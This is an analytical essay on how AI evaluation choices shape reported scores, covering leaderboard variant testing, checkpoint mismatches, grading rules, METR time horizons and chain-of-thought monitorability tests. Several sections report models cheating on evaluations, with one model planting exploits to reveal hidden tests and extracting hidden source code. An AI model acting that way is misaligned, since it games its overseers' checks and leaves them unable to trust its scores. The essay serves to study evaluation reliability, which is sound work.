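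heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised entries and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. This problem differs from the winner's curse. Voters apparently did prefer the tuned variant, so more votes would have confirmed its rank, but that rank still would not have applied to the released model.

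Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later gave the *Financial Times* a broader account as he left the company. He said that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Kahn (2026) likewise writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, each tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores on those tasks. A table compiled this way can show scores that no single model achieves. LeCun's account is more credible because he was a senior insider, but he may not have seen the testing himself. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with the language-model project after the first Llama.

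Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test sets, the benchmark questions used to evaluate a finished model. This is a separate charge, because such training would inflate the released model's own scores. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* traces the claim to online rumours. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed uneven quality on services that were still setting up the model. LeCun's published remarks concern which models Meta tested, and neither support nor rebut the claim about test sets.

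### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 unreleased model variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested privately on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. A company could test variants in parallel without having to release them or publish their scores. Singh and colleagues had no access to those scores, so their count shows that Meta had the opportunity to pick the best of many variants, but not how much it gained by doing so.

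The paper estimates the possible gain by simulating a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1200. It reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but also a gain of about 100 points from testing only 10. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of head-to-head votes, and a 100-point lead about 64%. The two results are hard to reconcile, because a 50-point gain from the best of 20 requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a 100-point gain from the best of 10 requires about 65.

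In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen variance, and that this variance determined the size of the gain. (Singh and colleagues describe a more elaborate procedure, in which they generated sample votes and estimated scores from them.) LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

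The smaller figure, LMArena's 11 points, is close to what noise alone would produce. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 6 points on the Arena's scale. By this rough calculation, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points above their common true score. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ or far fewer votes. LMArena considers gains from real differences legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

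Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to the live leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a company that may keep the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose, and LMArena has its own reputation to defend.

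LMArena first responded publicly that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest. LMArena then announced that if a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in. Using new votes removes the winner's curse, but readers would still not learn how the other variants scored. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap private variants, for example at three per company. If all variants were equally good, the highest score would exceed their true score by an average of 2.0 standard errors with 27 variants and 0.85 with three.

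### An earlier checkpoint of o1

A model can also look less capable when the tested version differs from the released one. In its system card for the reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) described the model used in its dangerous-capability tests as "near-final" and "post-mitigation", meaning after safety training, and warned that figures for the released model might differ. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint".

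The version of o1 that OpenAI tested solved 13% of the collegiate hacking challenges, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had released earlier, solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. When readers asked online why the new model looked worse, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said that the company had run these tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the o1 that customers received.

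The blogger thezvi concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card did not describe the released model. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts did, and had received no substantive answer two days later. His conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because Roon's explanation covered the dangerous-capability tests and not necessarily the rest of the card. He also complained that the card gave no warning, overlooking the words "near-final", but readers could not have told from those words that the released model was noticeably better.

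Roon also argued that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to showcase its performance. That defence works only if the tested version is at least as capable as the released one, and by Roon's own account it was less capable. OpenAI rated o1 low risk in cybersecurity, based partly on these scores. The released model may well have deserved the same rating, but the published tests supported it less than they appeared to.

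### Near-final, final and every checkpoint

The GPT-5.4 card of March 2026 uses similar wording. OpenAI says that Irregular tested a "near-final, representative checkpoint", and it describes the version that Apollo Research tested in almost the same words. To rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, OpenAI relies on "evaluations of final checkpoints". It therefore uses tests of finished models to support its most reassuring claim, where a mismatch between the tested and released versions would do the most harm.

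Outside evaluators need time to work before a release, so they will often receive a model that is not quite finished. Calling that model "representative" implies that the remaining changes made little difference. A developer could support this claim by running one test on both checkpoints, but the GPT-5.4 card contains no such comparison. The test would also need to be large. With 100 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so the test could not reliably detect a 10-point difference between the checkpoints. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 5,000 tasks.

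Published figures for the same model also differ between reports. The GPT-5.4 card reports an average success rate of 11% on Irregular's long hacking scenarios, while Irregular's later comparison with GPT-5.5 reports 9% for GPT-5.4. A different checkpoint, a rerun or a change in the test could explain the difference. OpenAI's comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, and the company warns that they may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. A reader who compares scores from two models' launch cards may therefore be comparing the newer model with an outdated version of its predecessor.

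A developer that tests several checkpoints can report the final one, the highest score or all of them:

- The final checkpoint's score describes the model that people will use, if the developer releases that checkpoint unchanged. With one run on 100 tasks, it still carries the full 5-point error.
- The highest score suits a cautious judgement about danger. If even the highest of ten scores is below the threshold, the developer has a stronger case for ruling the capability out. As an estimate of the released model's ability, however, it runs about 8 points too high when the ten are equally good.
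- A full list lets readers calculate both. The average of ten independent scores has a standard error of only 1.6 points, and a checkpoint that really stands out remains visible.

For tests of harmful behaviour, the highest rate of misconduct is the cautious figure to report, and a developer who reports only the final checkpoint may leave out an earlier one that behaved badly. If later training really removed the behaviour, the earlier checkpoint is weak evidence about the risk to users, but it is still relevant to whether the training process tends to produce such behaviour.

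Developers must also choose between versions with and without safety training. OpenAI's 13% for o1 came from the safety-trained version, although the company said it aimed to test the "worst known case" before safeguards. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledges that it tested GPT-5 on biology questions in a "generally rail-free condition" and GPT-5.4 mini after safety training. It therefore added a second comparison that counts GPT-5.4 mini's refusals as successes, which moved that model from behind GPT-5 to ahead of it on two of the four tests. Its score rose from 71.67% to 77.77% on tacit laboratory knowledge, where GPT-5 scored 74.33%, and from 31.91% to 33.11% on troubleshooting expert-written laboratory protocols, where GPT-5 scored 32.75%.

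### Crashes, timeouts and reruns

Long tests on complicated software often break because a server goes down, a tool stops responding, or an attempt reaches its time limit before the model finishes. The evaluator can count the affected attempts as failures, leave them out or run them again, and this choice can change the score substantially. In its work on o1, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, for instance because the model had not used the tools correctly. If a model succeeded on 30% of attempts and 70% of its failures were spurious, its score would be 30% with all failures counted and 59% with the spurious ones left out. METR gave the spurious failures as one reason not to treat its result as an upper bound.

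Leaving out attempts that hit technical faults is harmless only if the faults occur at random. Timeouts usually aren't random, because hard tasks take longer. Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks that the model solves 80% of the time and 50 hard ones that it solves 20% of the time, for a true average of 50%. If 10 of the hard tasks time out and the evaluator drops them, the expected score rises to about 53%. If the evaluator counts them as failures, it falls to 48%.

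A fair rule for correcting faulty runs becomes biased when the evaluator applies it only to disappointing results. Some faults lower a score, such as a crash that counts as a failure, and others raise it, such as a broken grading program that passes every answer. Suppose that on a 100-task test with a true success rate of 50%, six attempts crash and six others pass through a grading error. These faults cancel out on average, so the expected score is still 50%. A team that inspects only the failures will find and rerun the crashed attempts, raising the expected score to 53%. A team that inspects only the successes will correct the grading errors, lowering it to 47%. Each correction is justified, but both teams' expected scores are less accurate than if they had checked nothing.

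Rerunning a whole test only when its score is unwelcome changes the average score as well as how often a model crosses a threshold. On 100 tasks with a true success rate of 50%, a team that reruns every score below 50% once and reports the second score will report 52% on average. If it keeps rerunning until a score reaches 50%, the average rises to about 54%. A team that wants a low score can shift the average down by the same amounts by rerunning scores above 50%. To avoid this bias, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a fault without looking at the score, for example from server error logs, and check successful and unsuccessful runs alike.

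Infrastructure faults can also remove a comparison from a report. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 Thinking performed significantly better than the comparison models on MLE-Bench, which tests models on data-science competitions, but it gives no score for GPT-5.3-Codex because of "infra issues". GPT-5.3-Codex had beaten GPT-5.4 on CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range, so it might have been the strongest competitor on MLE-Bench too. The missing score does little to weaken OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.4 is not High in AI self-improvement, because that conclusion depends on GPT-5.4's own scores. But the report leaves open whether GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.3-Codex at these tasks.

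## Grading: cheating, refusals, partial credit and curve fitting

After choosing which attempts to include, an evaluator has to score each one. Some clearly succeed or fail, but evaluators can defend more than one score when the model finds the answer key, declines to answer or completes four steps out of five.

Suppose a model attempts a test 20 times. It passes 8 times without cheating, passes 6 times by cheating and fails 6 times.

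| Rule for the six cheated attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| Count them as successes | 14 / 20 | 70% |
| Discard them | 8 / 14 | 57% |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, of which 8 succeed by permitted means, 6 get past the scorer by cheating and 6 fail. Counting the cheats as failures gives 40%, which is how often the model succeeded by permitted means. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which is how often it got past the scorer. Discarding them gives 57%, which estimates how often the model would succeed if it never cheated, assuming the six cheated attempts would otherwise have gone like the other 14. That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. If ten of the attempts were at an easy task, with 8 successes and 2 failures, and ten were at a hard one, with 6 cheats and 4 failures, discarding the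 cheats would leave 80% on the easy task and 0% on the hard one, which averages to 40% rather than 57%. The evaluator could also close the loophole and rerun the six attempts, which takes longer but doesn't need the assumption.

### The time horizon

METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It does not measure how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

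METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The model then attempts each task about six times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

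chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

Because the horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50%, a change in grading can move it much further than it moves a success rate. Suppose the 20 attempts above were all at tasks that take a person 20 hours, and the curve passes through the success rate on those tasks with a slope of 0.6, roughly what METR's results imply for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A success rate of 40% then implies a horizon of about 10 hours, 57% implies about 32 hours and 70% implies about 82 hours.

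Few tasks constrain the upper end of the curve. The task suite that METR enlarged in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

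| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Discarding left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, although it looks like a compromise between the other two rules. The results on the remaining tasks mostly show that the horizon is longer than those tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

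METR adopted its standard rule before testing Sol, so nobody chose it for the result it gave. But the interval of 5 to 40 hours leaves out uncertainty about which rule to use. Both of the other estimates fall outside it, so a reader who saw only the standard figure would badly underestimate the uncertainty.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The conclusion may well be right, but readers cannot check it from the time horizon. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked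 conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the review.

### How a few cheated attempts move a result

Cheating had already changed METR's results for earlier models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, OpenAI's term for earning a high score through a shortcut. Correcting for those attempts lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI sensibly concludes that a report should show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

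METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes close to that standard. An automated monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible reward hacks, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 attempts, about 4% of the total, as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes and lowered the top of the interval from 10 hours to 6. METR also calculated a deliberately generous figure by counting the hacks as successes and removing seven tasks it thought were faulty. The result was 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. Readers can therefore accept the conclusion without agreeing with METR about any particular attempt.

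The reviewers rejected almost half of the flagged attempts, so a stricter or looser panel could have produced a different horizon. Undetected cheating is harder to assess. The monitor caught 95% of a set of known reward hacks by other models, but that set leaves out any kind of hack that nobody has noticed yet.

A standing rule can also affect models unequally, because some cheat far more than others. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating probabilities of 78% for Grok and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those rates need not carry over to other tests, but they show what a grading rule could do. Suppose two models would each solve 60% of a test's tasks honestly, one cheats on 78% of its attempts and the other on 11%, and cheating always works:

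| Rule for cheating | Model that cheats 78% of the time | Model that cheats 11% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 13% | 53% |
| Success | 91% | 64% |
| Discarded | 60% | 60% |

In this example, which model looks more capable depends only on the rule for grading cheating. Discarding the runs where a model cheated gives the right answer only because the example assumes that the models cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks.

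### Fitting the curve

Even when nobody disputes a single pass or failure, METR has to choose how to fit the curve. Until March 2026, its software picked the values of *h* and β that maximised

*C* × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve predicts the observed results. The β² term penalizes steep curves, and a larger *C* weakens that penalty. METR, which had set *C* to 10, had included the penalty by mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat, and for the strongest models a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. On 3 March METR raised *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect. In a research note later that month, METR (2026) reported that the correction had lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less.

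The note also examines choices that are not mistakes. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a failure on one of them strongly affects the fit. A failure that the curve predicted with 0.1% probability lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure predicted with 50% probability. The software reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve.

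METR demonstrated the effect by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. By the formula above, the original and altered curves predict similar success rates on four-hour tasks, about 66% and 68%. At 24 hours, where METR has few tasks, they predict about 40% and 28%.

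METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the left-out results. A version with the same slope for every model did best. The note's figures imply that this version would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12, so an indicative threshold of 10 hours would fall between the two. Predictive accuracy is a good basis for choosing a method because it does not depend on which horizon anyone would prefer.

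The human times are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. Allowing for this noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% under the standard curve, though METR stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain. In a separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raises horizons by 28–47%. Doubling times, which describe how fast horizons grow, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If that holds up, claims about the speed of progress are safer than claims that a model has or has not reached a horizon of a given number of hours.

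METR expects that most reasonable modelling choices would keep results within its published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. It thinks task selection adds more uncertainty than the curve fit. This should reassure anyone who reads the intervals, but if a developer compares only the central estimate with a threshold, its conclusion would still depend on the choice of curve.

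### Refusals

A model that declines to answer a dangerous question may still know the answer, so the GPT-5.4 card gives two scores for tacit laboratory knowledge. The score is above the experts' 80% if refusals count as successes and below it if they don't. OpenAI found the same for GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex.

A model that answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and refuses a share *r* would score between *a* and *a* + *r* if it answered everything. It would reach the upper limit only if it knew the answer to every question it refused. If it knew those answers as often as it knew the others, it would score *a* / (1 − *r*).

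GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct. If both scores come from a single pass over the 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. It was therefore right on 86% of the 44 questions it answered, compared with the experts' 80%. To match the experts over the whole test, it would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Astra may have refused the hardest questions, but the lower score alone would have been a poor measure of its knowledge.

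Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse removes most of the guesswork about how to grade refusals. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final checkpoint. If evaluators can't test such a version, publishing the scores under both grading rules at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

The same refusal can count as a pass in one chapter of a system card and a failure in another. OpenAI's tests of disallowed content use a metric called not_unsafe, which checks that the model produced nothing the company's policies forbid, so a refusal passes. In a capability test, a refusal counts as a failure unless the evaluator adjusts the score. A more cautious model could therefore look safer in both chapters, with better behaviour scores and lower apparent capability, without having lost any knowledge.

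### Partial and all-or-nothing credit

OpenAI grades several GPT-5.4 capability tests on an all-or-nothing basis. In Monorepo-Bench, where the model reproduces changes to a large internal codebase, its code must pass every hidden test for the task. MLE-Bench requires at least a bronze medal in a data-science competition, and a Cyber Range intrusion counts only if the model reaches the final objective.

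Suppose a task has five steps and the model completes each with probability 80%, independently. With credit for each step, it scores 80%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it scores 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a new version completes each step 90% of the time, the first score rises by 10 points to 90%, while the second rises by 26 points to 59%. A developer could describe the same improvement as modest or dramatic, depending on which score it reports.

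All-or-nothing credit is fair when the unfinished work is useless, as with a program that does not run. It is less suitable when a person could supply the missing step. A model that fails every complete intrusion scenario can still be a real help to an attacker who can do the stages it fails, or hire someone who can.

Pass/fail grading can also hide progress. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a programmer more than 20 hours, one of them a program that tells users when and where to stargaze. The model failed all five attempts at each project, just as GPT-5 had, but in one of the stargazing attempts it got notably further than GPT-5.

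The unit of credit also matters in tests of behaviour. For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI writes that it evaluates whether any of the model's replies violates its policies, but defines the reported metric as the share of replies that comply. If every conversation had ten replies and exactly one broke the policies, the model would score 90% by reply and 0% by conversation. Scoring by conversation is more informative because a user in distress experiences the whole conversation.

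Rubrics, which award points for specific features of an answer, allow finer grading but leave evaluators to choose the criteria. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 63.3%. It also scored lower on the harder questions, but it scored higher on a variant called HealthBench Consensus, at 96.6% against 94.5%. OpenAI published all three results. If OpenAI had published only the Consensus result, GPT-5.4 would have looked like an improvement.

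### Model graders

Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the grader. Its mistakes distort scores in a predictable way. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time will score 26%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 74%. If the developer switches to a grader that makes half as many mistakes of each kind, those scores become 23% and 77%, although neither model has changed.

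False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of honest answers as deceptive, a model that never deceives will show a deception rate of 1%, and a model that deceives in 1% of its answers will show about 2%. Much of the difference between two published rates this low could come from the grader.

Two graders can also disagree because they check different things. For the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI tested whether a monitoring model could detect suspect behaviour by reading GPT-5.4's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. In the Memory tests, the monitor often flagged reasoning that openly used a hint planted in the model's memory. A different model graded only the final answers and judged that the hint had not biased them, so OpenAI's scoring treated the monitor's flags as false alarms. This lowered the monitorability score, even though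 the monitor may have described the reasoning correctly.

OpenAI's staff examined samples by hand and concluded that mismatched graders probably explained a substantial part of the large falls in scores on the Memory tests and on another group of tests called Anti-Scheming. OpenAI published the poor scores along with this explanation, and said it could not entirely rule out another cause in the Memory tests. But the card describes no similar check of the Impossible Tasks group, where the score had risen, even though a grader mismatch could raise a score as easily as lower one.

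As with a change of *k*, a developer who changes graders should rescore the older model's saved answers. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5.4. It introduced a new version of its test of whether a model asks users to confirm risky actions, and ran it on earlier models too.

Some tasks have no reliable automatic grader. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in its November 2026 update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Human judgement is probably the best available measure for such tasks, but a yes-or-no verdict does not show how close any design came to being useful, and other judges might set a different threshold.

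### Matching the rule to the claim

METR tried to settle many of these questions in guidelines from March 2024, when evaluators worried mainly about tests that made models look too weak. The guidelines sorted failures by whether evaluators could easily fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as software bugs and ethical refusals, were poor evidence about ability, and an evaluator could fix the problem, rerun the attempt or simply count it as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, still counted as failures. "Tradeoffs" were an intermediate category of failures that had an easy fix for one task, but the fix might cause trouble on others. METR let evaluators choose how to treat these, within limits. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

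The guidelines also warned evaluators not to use their discretion to exclude or rerun attempts as a way to lower the total score, and treated a significantly lower score afterwards as evidence of gaming. METR's later practice of counting cheating attempts as failures does lower scores, by more than half for GPT-5.4. This is compatible with the guidelines because a success achieved by cheating is not evidence of the intended skill. But the warning still applies to an evaluator who is paid by, or works for, a developer that would benefit from a low score. When evaluators suspected memorised answers, the guidelines asked them to collect specific evidence before excluding a high-scoring task, and the same standard would suit accusations of cheating.

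The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to establish:

| Claim | Cheated attempt | Refusal | Unfinished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | Failure | Failure | Failure, unless the finished part is dangerous by itself |
| The model cannot do this | Success, or rerun without the loophole | Success, or rerun on a version that does not refuse | Credit for each completed step |
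| Model A is more capable than model B | Same rule for both, with the alternatives shown | Same rule for both, with the alternatives shown | Same rule for both |
| The model follows its instructions | Misconduct, reported as a result | Depends on whether the request was legitimate | Failure only if the model hides it |

Counting cheating as failure works well for showing that a model has an ability, because every remaining success is genuine. It is much weaker support for the claim that the model lacks the ability, since an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show what the model would have done honestly. For Sol, the cautious rule gave a horizon beyond 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so the test could not rule out a dangerous level by itself, and METR was right to look for other evidence.

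Cheating can also be evidence of an ability the task wasn't meant to measure. A model that extracts hidden source code from a test environment has failed the programming task but shown some skill at breaking into systems. If the evaluator records only a zero, the cybersecurity team may never learn about that skill.

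## Choosing task subsets and dropping evaluations

A score depends on how the evaluator grades each attempt and on which tasks it includes in the average. A developer can change that set of tasks by leaving out those that would not run or that look faulty. It can also drop a whole test between one system card and the next.

### Bounds for missing tasks

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and the evaluator runs only *m* of them, with an average score of *s*. If the model would have failed every missing task, its score on the full benchmark is *sm*/*N*. If it would have solved them all, the score is higher by the share of tasks that are missing:

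*sm*/*N* ≤ full score ≤ *sm*/*N* + (*N* − *m*)/*N*

OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 Thinking on 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges, so the lowest and highest possible scores on the full benchmark are 15 points apart, whatever the model scored on those 34. In 2025 OpenAI also reported results on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real open-source projects, so the gap there is 4.6 points.

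| Test | Score on the tasks run | If all missing tasks fail | If all missing tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, 34 of 40, example score | 80% | 68% | 83% |
| CVE-Bench, 34 of 40, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86.27% | 73.3% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 477 of 500, example score | 80% | 76.3% | 80.9% |

Missing challenges can lower a high score much more than they can raise it. If a model scores 80% on 34 challenges, including the missing six could lower its score by 12 points or raise it by 3. These bounds don't show which outcome is likely. If the missing challenges resemble the others, the score would hardly change. But OpenAI left them out because of "infrastructure challenges porting the eval", and applications that are awkward to install on a test server could be harder or easier to attack than the rest. OpenAI lists the kinds of application it covered but does not name the six it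 omitted. If it did, outsiders could look up how other models performed on them, since CVE-Bench is public.

Running two models on the same 34 challenges makes the comparison fairer, but it does not settle which is better on all 40. GPT-5.4 Thinking leads GPT-5.4 mini by one challenge out of 34, so on the full set it could be anywhere from five challenges behind to seven ahead. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again used 34 of the 40 challenges and gave the same explanation. Keeping the subset fixed helps readers follow the trend, but a porting problem that lasts through two releases looks more like a permanent change to the benchmark.

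Even leaving out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified can reverse a ranking. Suppose one developer reports 75% on 477 problems and a rival reports 73% on all 500. The first model appears to lead by two points, but if it failed the other 23 problems, it would score 71.6% on the full set and trail by more than one point.

### Recounting the Cyber Range

OpenAI reports a 47% success rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the Cyber Range, counting four scenarios without a result as failures. Excluding those four raises the rate to 64%. The table splits the other models' results in the same way.

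| Model | All 15 scenarios | The 11 with results for every model | The other 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 (47%) | 7 (64%) | no result |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 (53%) | 8 (73%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 (80%) | 10 (91%) | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 (73%) | 10 (91%) | 1 |

The 64% pass rate, which excludes the four missing scenarios, probably overstates what GPT-5.2 Thinking would have scored on the whole set. In the footnote to the 47% figure, OpenAI calls that figure a lower bound but also reports that testing suggested the model would be unlikely to pass the missing scenarios. Other models' results make this plausible. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, and on the other 11 it passed every scenario that GPT-5.2 Thinking passed and one more. The four are also harder than the rest, since the three models with full results passed them 3 times out of 12 and passed the other scenarios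 28 times out of 33.

The worst-case bounds alone would not support that conclusion. If GPT-5.2 Thinking had passed all four, it would have scored 73%, the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking. Readers have to rely on testing that OpenAI mentions but does not describe. The footnote would have been much more useful if it had given the number of scenarios and attempts in that testing.

The choice of denominator hardly affects the improvement from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is about 27 points either way, but it does affect the comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as a step down from that model on the Cyber Range, but the whole difference is one scenario, Firewall Evasion, and the models tie on the 11 shared scenarios. A one-scenario difference is also weak evidence because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds even once in 16 attempts.

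Counting blanks as failures is cautious only for some claims. Counting an older model's blanks as failures exaggerates progress, if it has any effect. When the question is whether a new model is dangerous, counting its blanks as failures would make it look safer, so the cautious choice would be to count them as passes.

### Two monitorability tests

OpenAI has also dropped two of its monitorability tests, in which a second model, the monitor, reads the tested model's chain of thought. The suite for GPT-5.4 Thinking has 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Its score, g-mean², is the share of problem cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. With 90% on both rates, a monitor gets 81%. If it still flags 90% of problem cases but leaves only 50% of harmless cases alone, it gets 45%.

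OpenAI has published two conflicting accounts of GPT-5.4 Thinking's monitorability. In the original card of 5 March 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability was lower than GPT-5 Thinking's in the Memory tests, the Impossible Tasks group and a group of health questions with missing evidence. It also reported that monitorability had "improved substantially", to near 100%, in the agentic misalignment group, which includes the Anti-Scheming tests. In a revision dated 24 April, OpenAI reported substantial falls in Memory and agentic misalignment, and a rise in Impossible Tasks. The revision describes a filter for noisy cases that the original does not mention, but the filter applies to only one type of test, and OpenAI does not say why the results for agentic misalignment and Impossible Tasks reversed.

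In the same revision, OpenAI announced that it would drop its Anti-Scheming and Memory evaluations from future system cards until it had versions with better grading. It had already left both out of the GPT-5.5 card, published the day before. Readers therefore learned of the decision only after it had taken effect, though OpenAI may have made it earlier.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for dropping the tests. It published the poor scores, explained what it thought had gone wrong and said what would have to change before it brought them back. Its reason would apply whatever the scores were, because good scores are as unreliable as bad ones when the grader and the monitor check for different things. The evidence is strongest for Memory, where the monitor often described the reasoning correctly.

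But OpenAI looked for the fault after the scores had fallen, and its grading explanation is incomplete. If the same mismatch affected the older models' scores, it cannot explain a drop unless GPT-5.4 Thinking behaved differently from them. OpenAI mentions one such difference. On exactly these two tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning was much shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's, while across the whole suite it was only slightly shorter. OpenAI also finds that monitors generally do better when they have more reasoning to read, so part of the fall could be a real effect of the shorter reasoning.

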